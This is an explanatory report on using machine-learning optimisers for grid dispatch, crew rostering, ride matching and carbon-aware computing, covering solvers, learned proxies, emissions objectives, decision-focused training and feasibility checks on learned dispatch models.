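# Delegating scheduling and dispatch decisions to machine-learning optimisers

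## What do dispatch and scheduling systems decide, and where does machine learning enter?

Dispatch means deciding, in or near real time, which resource serves which demand, such as which power plant runs or which driver takes a trip. Scheduling means assigning people, machines or tasks to times in advance. Power grids, airlines, hospitals, data centres and ride-hailing firms do both, and in many of them software already makes most of the choices.

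People have to give such a program limits and an objective, the quantity it must minimise or maximise, such as fuel cost or waiting time. A hard constraint is a limit that no accepted decision may break, and a decision that satisfies every hard constraint is feasible. Breaking a softer limit adds a penalty to the objective, so the program can accept a breach if gains elsewhere outweigh the penalty. A solver is a conventional program that computes its decision from an explicit mathematical model of the objective and the limits.

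### Three ordinary decisions

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) manages about 90% of the state's electric load. Every five minutes, its solver sets a target output for each generator, along with reserve capacity and prices. ERCOT's *Real-Time Market Operations* (2025), a set of training slides, lists the inputs as the generators' price offers, the limits of the transmission lines and the limits of each unit. The solver minimises total cost. One hard constraint is that a generator's target output plus the upward reserves it must hold ready cannot exceed its maximum sustainable output.

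ERCOT's *Real-Time Market* page links to a report that lists the penalty for violating each transmission limit that is reached or exceeded. The program therefore puts a price on exceeding a limit that an engineer would call physical. Demand and wind also keep changing between runs, as the Energy Systems Integration Group (ESIG) points out, and a separate automatic control adjusts some units every four seconds to hold the grid's frequency. A wrong dispatch target may overload a line or leave customers without power, while a wrong price shifts money between the firms that sell power and those that buy it.

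An airline makes its crew roster only once a month. Planners first build pairings, sequences of flights that start and end at the same airport, and then assign them to pilots. In *Accelerated windowing for the crew rostering problem with machine learning*, Racette, Quesnel and colleagues (2025) study a version of this problem that aims to maximise the pilots' total satisfaction. Each pilot spreads a similar budget of points over preferred flights and holidays, and the program maximises the total points of the preferences it grants. Hard constraints cap monthly flight hours and consecutive working days, and guarantee days off and rest between pairings. Each pairing left without a pilot incurs a penalty, because the airline would have to pay a reserve pilot high wages for few hours.

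When an airline makes a rostering error, pilots can lose rest or a holiday, passengers can have their flights cancelled, and the airline pays to fix it. A fault in American Airlines' trip-trading software (not an optimiser) let pilots drop thousands of trips around a July 4th weekend, putting about 12,000 flights at risk of delay or cancellation. According to Flying's *Inside the American Airlines Scheduling Disaster That Wasn’t*, the airline put the trips back on the pilots' schedules and offered double pay for them.

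Ride-hailing is the fastest of the three. *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023) describes how Lyft gathers the open requests and free drivers every few seconds and matches them in one calculation. Each possible pair gets a weight for how good the match would be, and the objective is to maximise the total weight. Leaving shared rides aside, the hard constraints are that each driver gets at most one rider and each rider at most one driver. A poor match makes the rider wait longer and takes up time the driver could have spent on another fare.

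### Solvers came first

Dispatch and scheduling systems can make these decisions without machine learning. Jacques Carpentier formulated optimal power flow in 1962, according to the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's series *Optimal Power Flow and Formulation Papers*. The problem is to find the cheapest generator outputs that meet demand within the network's limits. Lyft can solve its matching problem with the Hungarian method, which dates from 1955.

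Airlines had a strong reason to automate crew scheduling early because crew is their largest cost after fuel (*Linear lexicographic optimization and preferential bidding system*, 2022). Air New Zealand had an optimisation-based rostering system for its international flight attendants in 1989, according to OR/MS Today (2000). American Airlines' program for building crew pairings saved more than $20 million a year, and ten major airlines and a railroad bought it, according to *Recent Advances in Crew-Pairing Optimization at American Airlines*. *Flight Crew Scheduling* reports savings of $16 million a year at United, on problems of up to 1,700 flights a day.

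In these fields, the question is usually whether a learned component may replace or steer a solver, and rarely whether a computer may decide at all. A learned optimiser is a system in which a component trained on data either makes the decision or influences it, and influencing it is much more common in practice. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, reviews deployments in advertising, dispatch, inventory and cooling, and finds that firms tend to give the learned component one narrow job and keep their existing solver or controller around it.

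Solvers leave gaps that machine learning might fill. They rely on estimates of future conditions. They can also be slow. Fifty years after Carpentier's work, FERC still knew of no fast, robust way to solve the full alternating-current problem, and grid operators solve an approximation instead. A solver that finds the best answer for the current minute may also leave the system poorly prepared for the next hour. Where decisions must be made too quickly for a full optimisation, engineers have long relied on rules of thumb.

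### Where the learned part sits

Forecasting is the least intrusive use of machine learning. A model predicts demand, wind or battery charge without changing how decisions are made. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes two such tools, one for the charge in the grid's batteries and one for large flexible loads. They forecast two hours ahead in five-minute steps, and a day and a week ahead in hourly steps, and staff see the results in an internal analysis tool. The document mentions using machine learning to speed up ERCOT's power-flow calculations only as a possibility.

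A forecast is easy to check against what happened, and the solver's model can still be inspected. But a solver does not check whether its inputs are correct, so it can find the best answer to the wrong problem without any sign of error. ERCOT traced most of its market-pricing anomalies to erroneous input data, and its rule-based checks could leave some issues undetected for over six months. Nothing suggests that learned forecasts caused those errors, but they show that bad inputs can persist for months even when the optimisation is working properly.

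A learned proxy goes further by predicting the solver's answer directly, without solving the problem. *Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch* (2025) addresses studies that need tens or hundreds of thousands of similar dispatch solutions, each of which a proxy can produce in milliseconds. It also says that the lack of strong worst-case guarantees has held back adoption. A proxy that is excellent on average may still be badly wrong in a case where the error has serious consequences.

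A proxy's answer can be checked, even though nobody can read the reasons for it off the proxy's weights. A program can test the proposed dispatch against every hard constraint, and if the dispatch fails, a repair step can change it until it is feasible. The program can also check the dispatch's cost, because the self-certifying design predicts a lower bound on the best possible cost alongside the dispatch. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feasible proposal costs $101,000 and the bound proves that no feasible dispatch could cost less than $100,000. The optimality gap, meaning how much worse the proposal scores than the best feasible decision, is then at most 1%. If the user tolerates only 0.5%, the program discards the proposal and runs the exact solver as the fallback, meaning the conventional method that takes over when the learned one fails a check.

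Some systems learn from experience instead of from a solver's answers. They use reinforcement learning, which trains a policy (a rule that maps the current situation to an action) from the rewards that follow its actions. This suits problems where each choice affects later options. A driver sent to the airport will be free there half an hour later, which may be good or bad for the next riders. Azagirre and colleagues estimate each driver's future earnings as conditions change and use the estimates in the match weights, while an ordinary matching method still pairs drivers with riders.

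A learned policy is harder to inspect. A program can still confirm that each action is feasible, but there may be no solver's answer to compare the policy with, because the solver's model left out the long-run effects. The difficulty also depends on the form of the learned part. Rawat reports that at the Chinese ride-hailing firm DiDi, it is a table with one value per location, which an engineer can read, whereas a large neural network can't be read this way. Live trials give better evidence. In a switchback experiment, for example, a company turns a new method on and off for a whole market or site in alternating periods. Lyft ran such experiments for weeks before its global rollout.

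Finally, machine learning can be used before deployment. A search program, now often a language model that writes and revises code, looks for a better scheduling rule, and the best rule it finds then runs as ordinary software. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that its AlphaEvolve system found a rule for Borg, the software that assigns computing jobs to machines in Google's data centres. At the time of the report, the rule had been in production for over a year and recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. *HeuriGym* (2025) tests language models on writing such rules for several problems, including airline crew pairing.

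Such a rule is the easiest of the four to inspect. Engineers can read it, debug it and run it on any case, and it does not change while it runs. Even short, readable code can fail in situations the search never covered, so the rule still needs testing.

### Four levels of delegation

How much a learned component may do on its own can be judged by what has to happen before its output takes effect, which is a separate question from where it sits in the system.

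- **Recommendation.** The system recommends, and a person makes the decision. A planner who looks at a machine-made draft roster and then builds the real one is working at this level.
- **Approval.** The system prepares a specific action and carries it out once a person says yes. *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023) takes an agent built for fully autonomous grid control and puts it behind an operator. The agent proposes switching actions in under three seconds, and the operator confirms one before it reaches the live grid.
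- **Checked autonomy.** The system acts alone, within limits that an independent check enforces. A learned proxy whose every answer must pass a proof, with a solver as fallback, belongs here.
- **Unchecked autonomy.** The system acts alone and no such check stands between its output and the world.

Speed rules out some of these options. Three seconds gives a grid operator time to think about a switching action, but nobody can approve thousands of ride requests a minute one at a time. For fast decisions, the realistic choice is between autonomy with a check and autonomy without one. Much then depends on whether the check is independent, which requires that it still work when the learned part is wrong. Rawat describes a cooling controller for commercial buildings that discards any setting it predicts would break a comfort or safety limit, and returns control to the old controller if no setting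 is left. This is a real safeguard, but the predictions of future sensor readings come from the learned model itself, so a model that misjudges the building may also misjudge which settings are safe, even with the margin for uncertainty that the designers added.

One system can also be at two levels at once. Lyft's matching method guarantees that no driver gets two riders, whatever the learned weights are, but it cannot detect poor weights. The level therefore applies to a particular decision and limit, and calling a whole system "autonomous" hides this.

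*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026), a paper on AI in critical infrastructure, instead classifies systems by the human's role. In one mode, a supervisor watches the system and can interrupt it or take over. In another, the system runs without routine human involvement but has preset safety limits and fallbacks. Most of what the paper treats as full automation would therefore count as checked autonomy in this report, provided the limits hold independently of the model. The paper supports more autonomy only where people can monitor the system, interrupt it and take back control in time.

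### What "safe" means, and what it leaves out

Delegation is safe when three conditions hold:

- The system respects its limits. Every decision that takes effect is feasible.
- The harm stays bounded when the model is wrong. Models go wrong most predictably under distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a model was trained on and those it meets in use, such as a storm worse than any in the data.
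- Someone can correct the decision in time to matter.

The amount of harm a mistake could do doesn't determine whether it can be corrected. A bad ride match breaks no limit and does small, bounded harm, but the rider can't recover the ten minutes lost. American Airlines' trip-trading fault could have done enormous harm, but it was still correctable because the airline found it before the flights were due to leave. On a grid, the next dispatch run comes within five minutes, which is soon enough to correct a slightly expensive target but may be too late for an overloaded line. Rawat similarly says that reinforcement learning has worked where mistakes are bounded and reversible, but that live exploration is ruled out where a single mistake could be catastrophic and irreversible and no guardrail would catch it.

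A feasible roster that scores 5% below the best one is still safe. A safe roster may also be unfair or unwise, because all three conditions take the objective as given. Calling the objectives fixed assumes that somebody with the authority to do so has already settled the trade-offs. Two airlines can run the same solver on the same flights, but if one maximises total satisfaction and the other meets the most senior pilots' preferences first, different people will get Christmas off.

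The Texas grid has such a settlement in writing. Its solver may leave the system short of reserves at a penalty, and the state's Public Utility Commission decided what those penalties should reflect. ERCOT's *TAC Report* (2025) records an objection from the independent market monitor, who was concerned that the resulting penalties would keep the solver from trading one type of reserve against another efficiently. An objective can thus be fixed for the program while people still argue about it. If the objective later changes, a learned proxy that imitates the old solver keeps producing the old answers until someone retrains it.

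## How are cost and emissions written into an optimiser?

An optimiser that minimises cost accounts for emissions only if someone writes them into the problem. The usual ways are to put a price on emissions in the objective, cap them with a hard constraint, or rank the goals so that the solver optimises the more important one first.

An invented example shows how the results differ. A grid needs 100 MWh of electricity in an hour. Coal costs $25/MWh and emits 0.9 tonnes of carbon dioxide per MWh, while gas costs $40/MWh and emits 0.4 tonnes. Each plant can supply at most 80 MWh. If the solver minimises only cost, it uses the full 80 MWh of coal and 20 MWh of gas. The total cost is $2,800, and emissions are 80 tonnes.

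### Prices, caps and rankings

Suppose emissions carry a price of p dollars per tonne. The solver now minimises fuel cost plus p times emissions, so a MWh of coal effectively costs 25 + 0.9p dollars and a MWh of gas costs 40 + 0.4p dollars. The two are equal when p is 30. Below that price the solver keeps the original dispatch, and above it the solver runs 20 MWh of coal and 80 MWh of gas, which costs $3,700 before the carbon charge and emits 50 tonnes.

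A cap of 65 tonnes gives a result in between. Moving one MWh from coal to gas costs an extra $15 and avoids half a tonne. To meet the cap, the solver has to avoid 15 tonnes, so it moves 30 MWh. It then schedules 50 MWh from each plant, at a total cost of $3,250.

Tightening the cap by one more tonne would mean moving another 2 MWh, which would add $30 to the cost. That $30 is the cap's shadow price, the change in the best achievable cost when a limit moves by one unit. Solvers for this kind of problem usually report the shadow price with the answer, so whoever set the cap can see what the last tonne cost.

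The shadow price equals the $30 carbon price at which the main fuel switches, but a $30 carbon price can't replace the cap. At exactly $30, both fuels cost $52/MWh and every feasible mix costs $5,200, so the solver may return any of them. At $29.99 it runs mostly coal, and at $30.01 mostly gas. No carbon price reliably produces the 50–50 dispatch. The jump happens because each plant's cost per MWh is constant. If each plant's cost per MWh rose steadily with its output, a carbon price could produce a specific mix.

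*Can Carbon-Aware Electric Load Shifting Reduce Emissions?* (Jiang, Huber and colleagues, 2025) finds the same all-or-nothing response among consumers in a simulated electricity market. Each consumer weighs the benefit of electricity against its price and a carbon cost, and usually buys either the maximum or the minimum amount. On a test grid with 73 nodes, carbon costs of $10 to $40 a tonne changed nothing, while costs of $80 to $100 cut emissions by about 11%.

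A strict ranking needs no exchange rate between dollars and tonnes. If emissions come first, the solver finds the lowest possible emissions (50 tonnes), then looks for the cheapest dispatch that achieves them. Only one dispatch does so here, and the grid pays $900 more than the minimum to avoid 30 tonnes. The solver would choose the same dispatch even if it added $90,000. If cost comes first, emissions matter only when several dispatches tie for cheapest, which doesn't happen here. Planners can soften a ranking with a tolerance. If cost comes first but may rise 10% above its minimum, to $3,080, the solver can move almost 19 MWh to gas and emissions fall to about 71 tonnes.

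| What the solver is given | Coal (MWh) | Gas (MWh) | Fuel cost | Emissions (t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost alone, or a carbon price below $30 | 80 | 20 | $2,800 | 80 |
| Cost first, with a 10% tolerance | 61 | 39 | $3,080 | 71 |
| A cap of 65 t | 50 | 50 | $3,250 | 65 |
| A carbon price above $30, or emissions first | 20 | 80 | $3,700 | 50 |

Prices and caps also behave differently when conditions change. A carbon price limits what the operator pays to avoid a tonne of emissions, so emissions can rise when avoiding them becomes more expensive. If gas rises to $70/MWh, the switch is worthwhile only at a carbon price above $90, so a grid with a $35 carbon price goes back to 80 tonnes. The cap still holds emissions at 65 tonnes, but fuel now costs $4,750.

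A cap can also become impossible to meet. If demand rises to 140 MWh, the cleanest possible dispatch emits 86 tonnes, so no dispatch can meet a 65-tonne cap. Operators often let the solver break such a limit at a penalty, but the penalty is again a price that someone has to choose. Engineers had trouble choosing penalties for a cooling plant, and hospitals face the same problem when they put a cost on people's time. Choosing a cap is no easier, and Jiang and colleagues point out that electricity consumers may have little idea what theirs should be.

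### Average or marginal emissions?

A grid operator can put each plant's emissions directly into the objective. A data centre choosing when to draw power doesn't control the plants, so it needs a figure for emissions per MWh of grid power. This can be the average, which is the grid's total emissions divided by its total generation, or the marginal figure, which is the extra emissions from one more MWh of demand.

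In the cost-only dispatch above, average emissions are 0.8 t/MWh, but marginal emissions are 0.4 because coal is already at its limit and gas would supply the next MWh. A carbon price above $30 lowers the average to 0.5 but raises the marginal figure to 0.9, because gas is then at its limit and coal would supply the next MWh.

Using average emissions instead of the emissions from the next MWh can reverse a decision. If demand in another hour is 170 MWh, with wind supplying 100 MWh and coal 70 MWh, the average is only 0.37 t/MWh, but coal would still supply the next MWh. If a data centre moves 10 MWh of work to this hour from the first hour, under the cost-only dispatch, the gas plant emits 4 tonnes less and the coal plant 9 tonnes more. Emissions therefore rise by 5 tonnes, although the average figures show a saving of 4.3 tonnes.

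Average and marginal carbon intensity often conflict on real grids too. *On the Implications of Choosing Average versus Marginal Carbon Intensity Signals* (Sukprasert, Bashir and colleagues, 2024) compared them in 65 regions and found a negative correlation in 36. Ontario's average is low because it relies on nuclear and hydro power, so a scheduler that follows the average sends work there from California. But gas plants may supply Ontario's extra demand, while California may have solar or wind power going to waste, so a scheduler that follows the marginal figure sends work the other way. When Sukprasert and colleagues delayed jobs using the average, they calculated that emissions fell by 18% on that measure but rose on the marginal one.

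For a decision about moving load, the marginal figure is at least the right kind of measure, because it estimates what the move will change. *Routing LLM Inference to the Cleanest Grid in Real Time* (2026), on sending language-model queries to different regions, makes this argument and says that using averages produces systematic errors in judging such moves.

The objection to marginal carbon intensity is that nobody can observe it. Wiesner and Kao (2025), in *Moving Beyond Marginal Carbon Intensity*, argue that markets and transmission limits make it virtually impossible to tell which power plant responded to a small change in demand. Providers have to estimate the figure with models, and different models can give very different results. Electricity Maps, a large provider of carbon data, says in *From power markets to reality does the marginal power plant really exist* that it stopped offering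 marginal figures in 2024 after almost a decade of work on them.

Wiesner and Kao would rather have grids report excess power, the electricity that would otherwise go to waste. This figure would also show how much load a scheduler could add before another plant had to start. In an hour with no surplus, however, it can't show whether coal or gas will meet the extra demand.

Even a perfect marginal figure applies only to small changes. In *One number per hour is not enough*, Shi and Yan (2026) modelled the fossil-fuel plants of PJM, the largest US grid operator, for every hour of 2025. In one January hour, a coal unit emitting 0.96 t/MWh was next in line to supply extra load. When they added 100 MW of load, that unit could supply only 47.5 MW before reaching its limit, and a gas unit emitting 0.40 t/MWh supplied the rest. The added load therefore caused average emissions of 0.66 t/MWh, which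 the marginal figure overstated by 45%. Removing 100 MW in the same hour would have avoided the full 0.96 t/MWh.

For an increase of 1,000 MW, the marginal figure was off by more than 10% in at least 60% of hours in every month except July. The model leaves out transmission limits, and Shi and Yan expect that including them would make such errors more common. They suggest that grid operators publish separate figures for a few standard sizes of increase and decrease.

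The average did worse in a different way, because it was almost always too low. PJM's monthly average was between 0.27 and 0.36 t/MWh, while a 100 MW increase in load caused about 0.65 t/MWh in January and 0.69 in July. Companies use averages when they report emissions by location under the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the main accounting standard. Shi and Yan calculate that a data centre reporting this way leaves out 47% to 59% of the emissions its added load causes. Those omitted emissions raise the regional average, so other consumers report them. A company that wants to lower its reported emissions therefore has a reason to follow the average even where doing so raises the grid's total emissions. A revision of the standard is due in 2028.

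### Delaying computer jobs

Carbon-aware computing means running flexible computer jobs when or where electricity is cleaner. *Carbon-Aware Computing for Datacenters* (Radovanović, Koningstein and colleagues, 2021) describes Google's system, which delays jobs that can wait, such as video processing, as long as they finish within 24 hours. The system leaves Search, Maps and cloud customers' machines alone.

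Each day, the system forecasts the next day's computing demand for every cluster of machines and gets hourly forecasts of the local grid's average carbon intensity. A solver then sets an hourly limit on each cluster's computing capacity, which is lower in hours when electricity is dirtier. Borg, Google's job-assigning software, starts fewer flexible jobs in those hours and queues the rest.

The objective contains two prices, one per kilogram of carbon dioxide and one per megawatt of a cluster's daily peak power. Without the price on peak power, the solver could crowd work into the cleanest hours, and Google might have to buy more machines. Hard constraints preserve the day's total flexible work and keep each site within its machine capacity and any contracted power limit. The solver also leaves spare capacity for forecast errors, so that flexible work runs short of capacity no more than about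 one day a month. If a cluster's demand comes close to its limit two days in a row, the system can stop delaying jobs there for a week.

Radovanović and colleagues tested the system for two months from February 2021 by randomly switching it on or off for each cluster every day. At the campus they report on, it cut average power use by 1–2% in the hours with the highest carbon intensity. They did not report how much carbon this saved, and warned that an estimate calculated from power use and carbon intensity might be wrong. When they raised the carbon price and allowed deeper cuts, the clusters did slightly less flexible work over the day, possibly because some jobs moved to other clusters. The solver's plan preserved the day's work, but the model didn't account for every way the people and programs submitting jobs could respond.

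A later Google study by Chen, Hasegawa and colleagues, including Radovanović and Koningstein, gives reason to doubt the choice of average intensity. *Reducing electric grid emissions using flexible data centers* (2026) simulated a 400 MW data centre throughout 2023 in a close replica of the Texas day-ahead market. The data centre could vary its load between 320 and 480 MW but had to use the same total energy each day. Following average intensity saved 10,900 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year at a northern site with plenty of wind power, but added 8,800 tonnes at an eastern site dominated by coal and gas.

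Following the local electricity price did better, saving 20,800 and 6,300 tonnes. Very low prices often mean wind power is going to waste, so extra demand adds almost no emissions. Prices help less when coal and gas cost about the same. Chen and colleagues therefore wrote a rule that chooses each day between following the price and other signals, and it saved 42,900 and 18,900 tonnes. Following the marginal figure also beat following the price at the northern site, but it raised the data centre's energy bill by 6%, whereas following the price lowered the bill by 13%.

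The best possible schedule at the northern site would have saved only 65,400 tonnes, which is about 0.04% of the Texas grid's emissions and 5.8% of the data centre's own footprint by the average method. No data centre could achieve this saving in practice, because calculating the schedule requires the grid operator's confidential data.

Other simulations disagree about how much delaying jobs can save:

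- *OpenDC-STEAM* (2026) simulated three workloads in 158 regions and found average savings of 0.74% to 2.85%, compared with up to 40% in earlier work. Part of the explanation it offers is that earlier studies looked only at the tasks and left out idle machines.
- *Quantifying the Carbon Reduction of DAG Workloads* (2025) studied jobs made of tasks that depend on one another. It found that emissions could fall by up to 25% on average without delaying the earliest possible finish. This is an upper bound, and the savings shrink when servers are busier.

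Moving work between places usually saves more than moving it in time. In the simulation by Chen and colleagues, shifting load both in time and between the two Texas sites saved considerably more than shifting it in time alone. Sukprasert and colleagues calculate savings of about 87% for a job that can run in the cleanest of their 65 regions, but that region wouldn't have room for everyone's jobs.

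The measured result is a small drop in power use at one campus, and the carbon savings all come from simulations or calculations. The simulations also assume that no power plants are added or removed. Over several years, however, extra demand can lead to new wind and solar farms. Chen and colleagues cite modelling in which short-run marginal figures perform worse than averages when this happens.

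### Training forecasts on the objective

The objective also affects what makes a good forecast. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an operator buys power a day ahead, and that each MWh of shortfall costs $100 and each MWh of surplus costs $20. Buying one more MWh saves $100 if demand exceeds the amount already bought, and wastes $20 if it doesn't. If F is the probability that demand stays below that amount, buying more is worthwhile while 100(1 − F) exceeds 20F. The two sides are equal when F is 100/120, so the operator should buy the 83rd percentile of demand, the level that demand exceeds one time in six.

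If demand is equally likely to fall anywhere between 80 and 120 MWh, its mean is 100 MWh and its 83rd percentile is about 113 MWh. Buying 100 MWh costs $600 on average in shortfalls and surpluses, while buying 113 MWh costs about $333. A model trained, as usual, to minimise squared error would predict the mean. Grid operators already make this kind of correction by hand. *Structured Differentiable Optimization for Efficient Decision-focused Learning in Power Systems* (2026) notes that California's grid operator may deliberately adjust a demand forecast, for example to have more capacity ready for rapid changes.

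The percentile formula works for one quantity with two fixed costs. On a grid with many plants and lines, the cost of an error depends on which limits the grid reaches as a result, and there may be no simple formula for the right adjustment. Decision-focused training lets a model learn that adjustment. The model makes a forecast, the solver uses it to choose a decision, and the training program scores the model on what that decision costs under the conditions that occurred.

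Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, developed a version for problems with uncertain costs. Their loss, the score that training tries to reduce, is the true cost of the chosen decision minus the true cost of the best one. In the coal and gas example without a carbon price, suppose a model must forecast the gas price, which will turn out to be $40. If it forecasts $60, it is $20 too high, but the solver still treats coal as cheaper, so the loss is zero. If it forecasts $24, it is $16 too low, and the solver treats gas as cheaper. The resulting schedule costs $3,700 instead of $2,800, a loss of $900. Training on squared error would favour the $24 forecast because it is closer to the true price.

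The example also shows why this loss is hard to train on. Lowering the forecast from $60 to $59 doesn't change the loss, but the loss jumps by $900 once the forecast drops below $25. Most training methods improve a model by following the slope of the loss, which here is zero almost everywhere. Elmachtoub and Grigas therefore train on a smoother substitute called SPO+. It is convex, so when the prediction model is linear, training can't get stuck at a point that is only locally lowest. Liu and Grigas (2021), in *Risk Bounds and Calibration for a Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method*, give conditions under which doing well on the substitute guarantees doing well on the real loss, with high probability.

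Elmachtoub and Grigas found significant gains, particularly when the prediction model was misspecified, meaning that it couldn't match the form of the real relationship. Such a model has to make errors somewhere, and their method puts them where they add less to the cost of the resulting decisions. On a small German test grid, *The Operational Value of Spatial Dependence in Renewable Forecast Scenarios* (2026) found that decision-focused training cut dispatch costs by 2.82%, even though the forecasts scored 18.5% worse on a standard accuracy measure. In another set of runs, doubling the price of a shortage reduced the gain from 3.31% to 2.76%.

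A forecast trained this way is harder to check, because an engineer who compares it with actual demand can't easily tell a useful bias from a fault. The forecast also depends on the prices used in training. If the cost of a shortfall in the purchasing example doubles to $200, the right percentile rises from the 83rd to the 91st. A model that predicts the whole range of possible demand can supply the new figure immediately, but one trained to output only the 83rd percentile needs retraining.

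Training a model on the quality of its decisions does not guarantee better ones. *Decision-Focused Learning for Multistage Stochastic Programs* (2026) applied this approach to scheduling repairs on power networks. It produced the lowest-cost schedules of the methods tested in all three cases with a limited repair budget. Without a budget limit, a simpler method that looks only a short way ahead had lower costs in two of three cases. The learned method also has no guaranteed limit on how far its costs can exceed the optimum when its simplified estimate of future costs differs from the real costs.

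## Can a learned dispatch model be kept within physical limits?

A neural network can produce a dispatch for a whole power grid in about a millisecond, but ordinary training doesn't stop it from producing one that overloads a line. Engineers can prevent this by having a separate program check each dispatch and correct or replace the bad ones. Networks designed to stay within the limits without this check have worked best in conditions close to their training data. But corrections take time, and they are more reliable on a simplified model of the grid than on the exact physics.

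### The exact problem and its approximation

A power grid is a network of buses, the points where lines, generators and customers connect. At bus i, generators produce pᵢ and customers draw dᵢ. Optimal power flow means choosing the outputs that minimise the total generation cost, Σ cᵢ(pᵢ), subject to four kinds of hard constraint:

- Power balances at every bus, so generation minus demand equals the power that leaves along the lines.
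- Each generator stays between its minimum and maximum output: pᵢ(min) ≤ pᵢ ≤ pᵢ(max).
- The flow on each line stays within the line's rating: |Sᵢⱼ| ≤ Sᵢⱼ(max).
- The voltage at each bus stays within its permitted range: Vᵢ(min) ≤ Vᵢ ≤ Vᵢ(max).

Power balance causes most of the difficulty. In an alternating-current grid, each bus has a voltage Vᵢ and an angle θᵢ, which measures how far its voltage cycle runs ahead of or behind the cycle at a reference bus. The balance at bus i is

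pᵢ − dᵢ = Vᵢ Σⱼ Vⱼ [Gᵢⱼ cos(θᵢ − θⱼ) + Bᵢⱼ sin(θᵢ − θⱼ)]

where G and B describe the electrical properties of the lines. A second equation of the same form covers reactive power, which flows back and forth without delivering energy but affects the voltage. Because these equations multiply voltages together and contain sines and cosines, a solver can stop at an answer that is only the best in its neighbourhood. It can also fail to find a feasible answer that exists.

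The linear approximation sets every voltage to its normal value, ignores the lines' resistance and assumes that angles differ little between neighbouring buses. The sine of a small angle is almost equal to the angle, so the balance becomes

pᵢ − dᵢ = Σⱼ Bᵢⱼ (θᵢ − θⱼ)

Solvers handle the linear version of the dispatch problem reliably, but it leaves out reactive power and assumes every voltage is at its normal level, so it can't show whether a dispatch would break a voltage limit. Engineers call the linear version DC and the exact one AC, although both describe an alternating-current grid. Most of the strong guarantees for learned models apply only to the DC version.

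### Penalties and balance repair

The simplest way to discourage violations is to add a penalty to the training loss whenever a prediction breaks a limit. This doesn't guarantee that any particular prediction will stay within the limits, because the penalty only influences the network's weights during training.

Zhu, Xu and Sun (2026), in *Real-Time Neural Distributed Energy Resources Dispatch with Feasibility Guarantees*, measured how much penalties help on local distribution networks with solar panels. On a 33-bus network, a model trained only to copy optimal answers produced a feasible dispatch in 47.7% of test cases, and penalties raised this to 87.2%. On a 129-bus network, the share rose from 8.8% to 69.4%. Without penalties, the average optimality gap on the larger network was only 0.4%, even though more than nine in ten answers were infeasible. Penalties raised the gap to 3.2%, probably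 because they push answers away from the limits, and the best dispatch often lies at a limit.

A repair step can restore the balance between supply and demand exactly. Suppose a model's proposed dispatch is 60 MW from one generator and 30 MW from another when demand is 100 MW. Each generator can produce up to 80 MW, so the first has 20 MW of headroom and the second has 50 MW. The missing 10 MW is one-seventh of the total headroom, so each generator raises its output by one-seventh of its own headroom. The outputs become 62.9 and 37.1 MW, which add up to 100 MW. If the proposed total were too high, the same rule would lower each generator's output towards its minimum.

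This works for any prediction within the generators' limits, as long as demand lies between their combined minimum and maximum. Designers can make the rule the last layer of the network, so that it trains with the repair in place. But the rule does not include the limits of the transmission lines. If the line from the second generator can carry only 32 MW, the repair raises that generator's output from an acceptable 30 MW to a level that overloads the line.

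Many learned dispatch models don't guarantee that line limits are met. *Loop-OPF* (Chehade and Zhu, 2026) compares eight earlier methods and finds that five balance power exactly. Only two of the eight enforce line limits. One does so by solving an extra optimisation problem, and the other does so if its learned mapping is valid. Four only penalise overloads during training, and two don't handle line limits at all.

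### Projection and solver recovery

A program can enforce all the limits together by replacing the network's proposal with the closest feasible dispatch. This step, called projection, finds the feasible outputs pᵢ that minimise Σ(pᵢ − qᵢ)², where qᵢ are the outputs the network proposed. With the 32 MW line limit, it changes the proposal of 60 and 30 MW to 68 and 32 MW.

On the linear problem, projection guarantees feasibility if a feasible dispatch exists and the projection uses the current limits. It doesn't guarantee the lowest cost, because the feasible dispatch closest to the model's proposal may not be the cheapest. As Chehade and Zhu point out, projection also requires solving a problem about as complex as optimal power flow, which uses up some of the time the learned model saved.

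On the exact problem, the set of feasible dispatches can have holes, which makes projection harder. Zhu and colleagues found a way to correct a proposal without a solver. Before operation, they calculate a formula that gives one safe dispatch for any combination of load and sunshine within a chosen range. When the network's proposal breaks a limit, the program tries the point halfway between the proposal and the safe dispatch. If that point is feasible, it next tries one closer to the proposal, and if not, one closer to the safe dispatch. It keeps halving the distance and returns the last point that passed.

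This made every test dispatch feasible on both networks. On the larger one, it took 7 milliseconds, compared with 159 for projection with a solver, but its average optimality gap was 3.7%, compared with 3.4% for projection. The guarantee holds only while conditions stay inside the chosen range. It also covers only networks without loops, which rules out most transmission grids, and a change in the network's layout would require a new formula.

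The last resort, when a proposal fails a check, is to give the case to a conventional solver. The solver can ignore the proposal or use it as the starting point for its search, which is called a warm start. *Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch* cites earlier work in which warm starts made solvers 2 to 25 times as fast. The final answer is then as reliable as the solver, which sometimes finds no answer to the exact problem.

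### Proving the worst case in advance

Formal verification checks a neural network before anyone uses it, and covers every input in a chosen range instead of a sample. The verifier uses the range of each input to calculate a range that must contain the output of each neuron in the first layer. It repeats this layer by layer until it has ranges for generator outputs, voltages and line flows. If those ranges lie within the limits, no input in the chosen range can cause a violation.

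The calculated ranges are usually wider than the true ones, so a safe network can fail the test. Verifiers reduce this problem by splitting the calculation into smaller cases, but the number of cases can grow very quickly.

In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) applied this method to neural networks for the exact problem, on systems of up to 793 buses. They let each load vary between 60% and 100% of its normal maximum. For one neural network on a 57-bus system, the worst violation of a generator's limit in 5,000 test cases was 0.10 in the scaled units engineers use, but the verifier could only prove that no violation exceeded 68.89, almost 700 times as much.

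Giraud and colleagues then trained a second network with a penalty on the calculated worst case. Its worst violation in the test cases was higher, at 0.30, but the proven maximum fell to 0.73. The second network's true worst case is therefore between 0.30 and 0.73, while the first network's is much less certain. They also proved that the second network would not overload a line on the 57-bus system at any load in the range.

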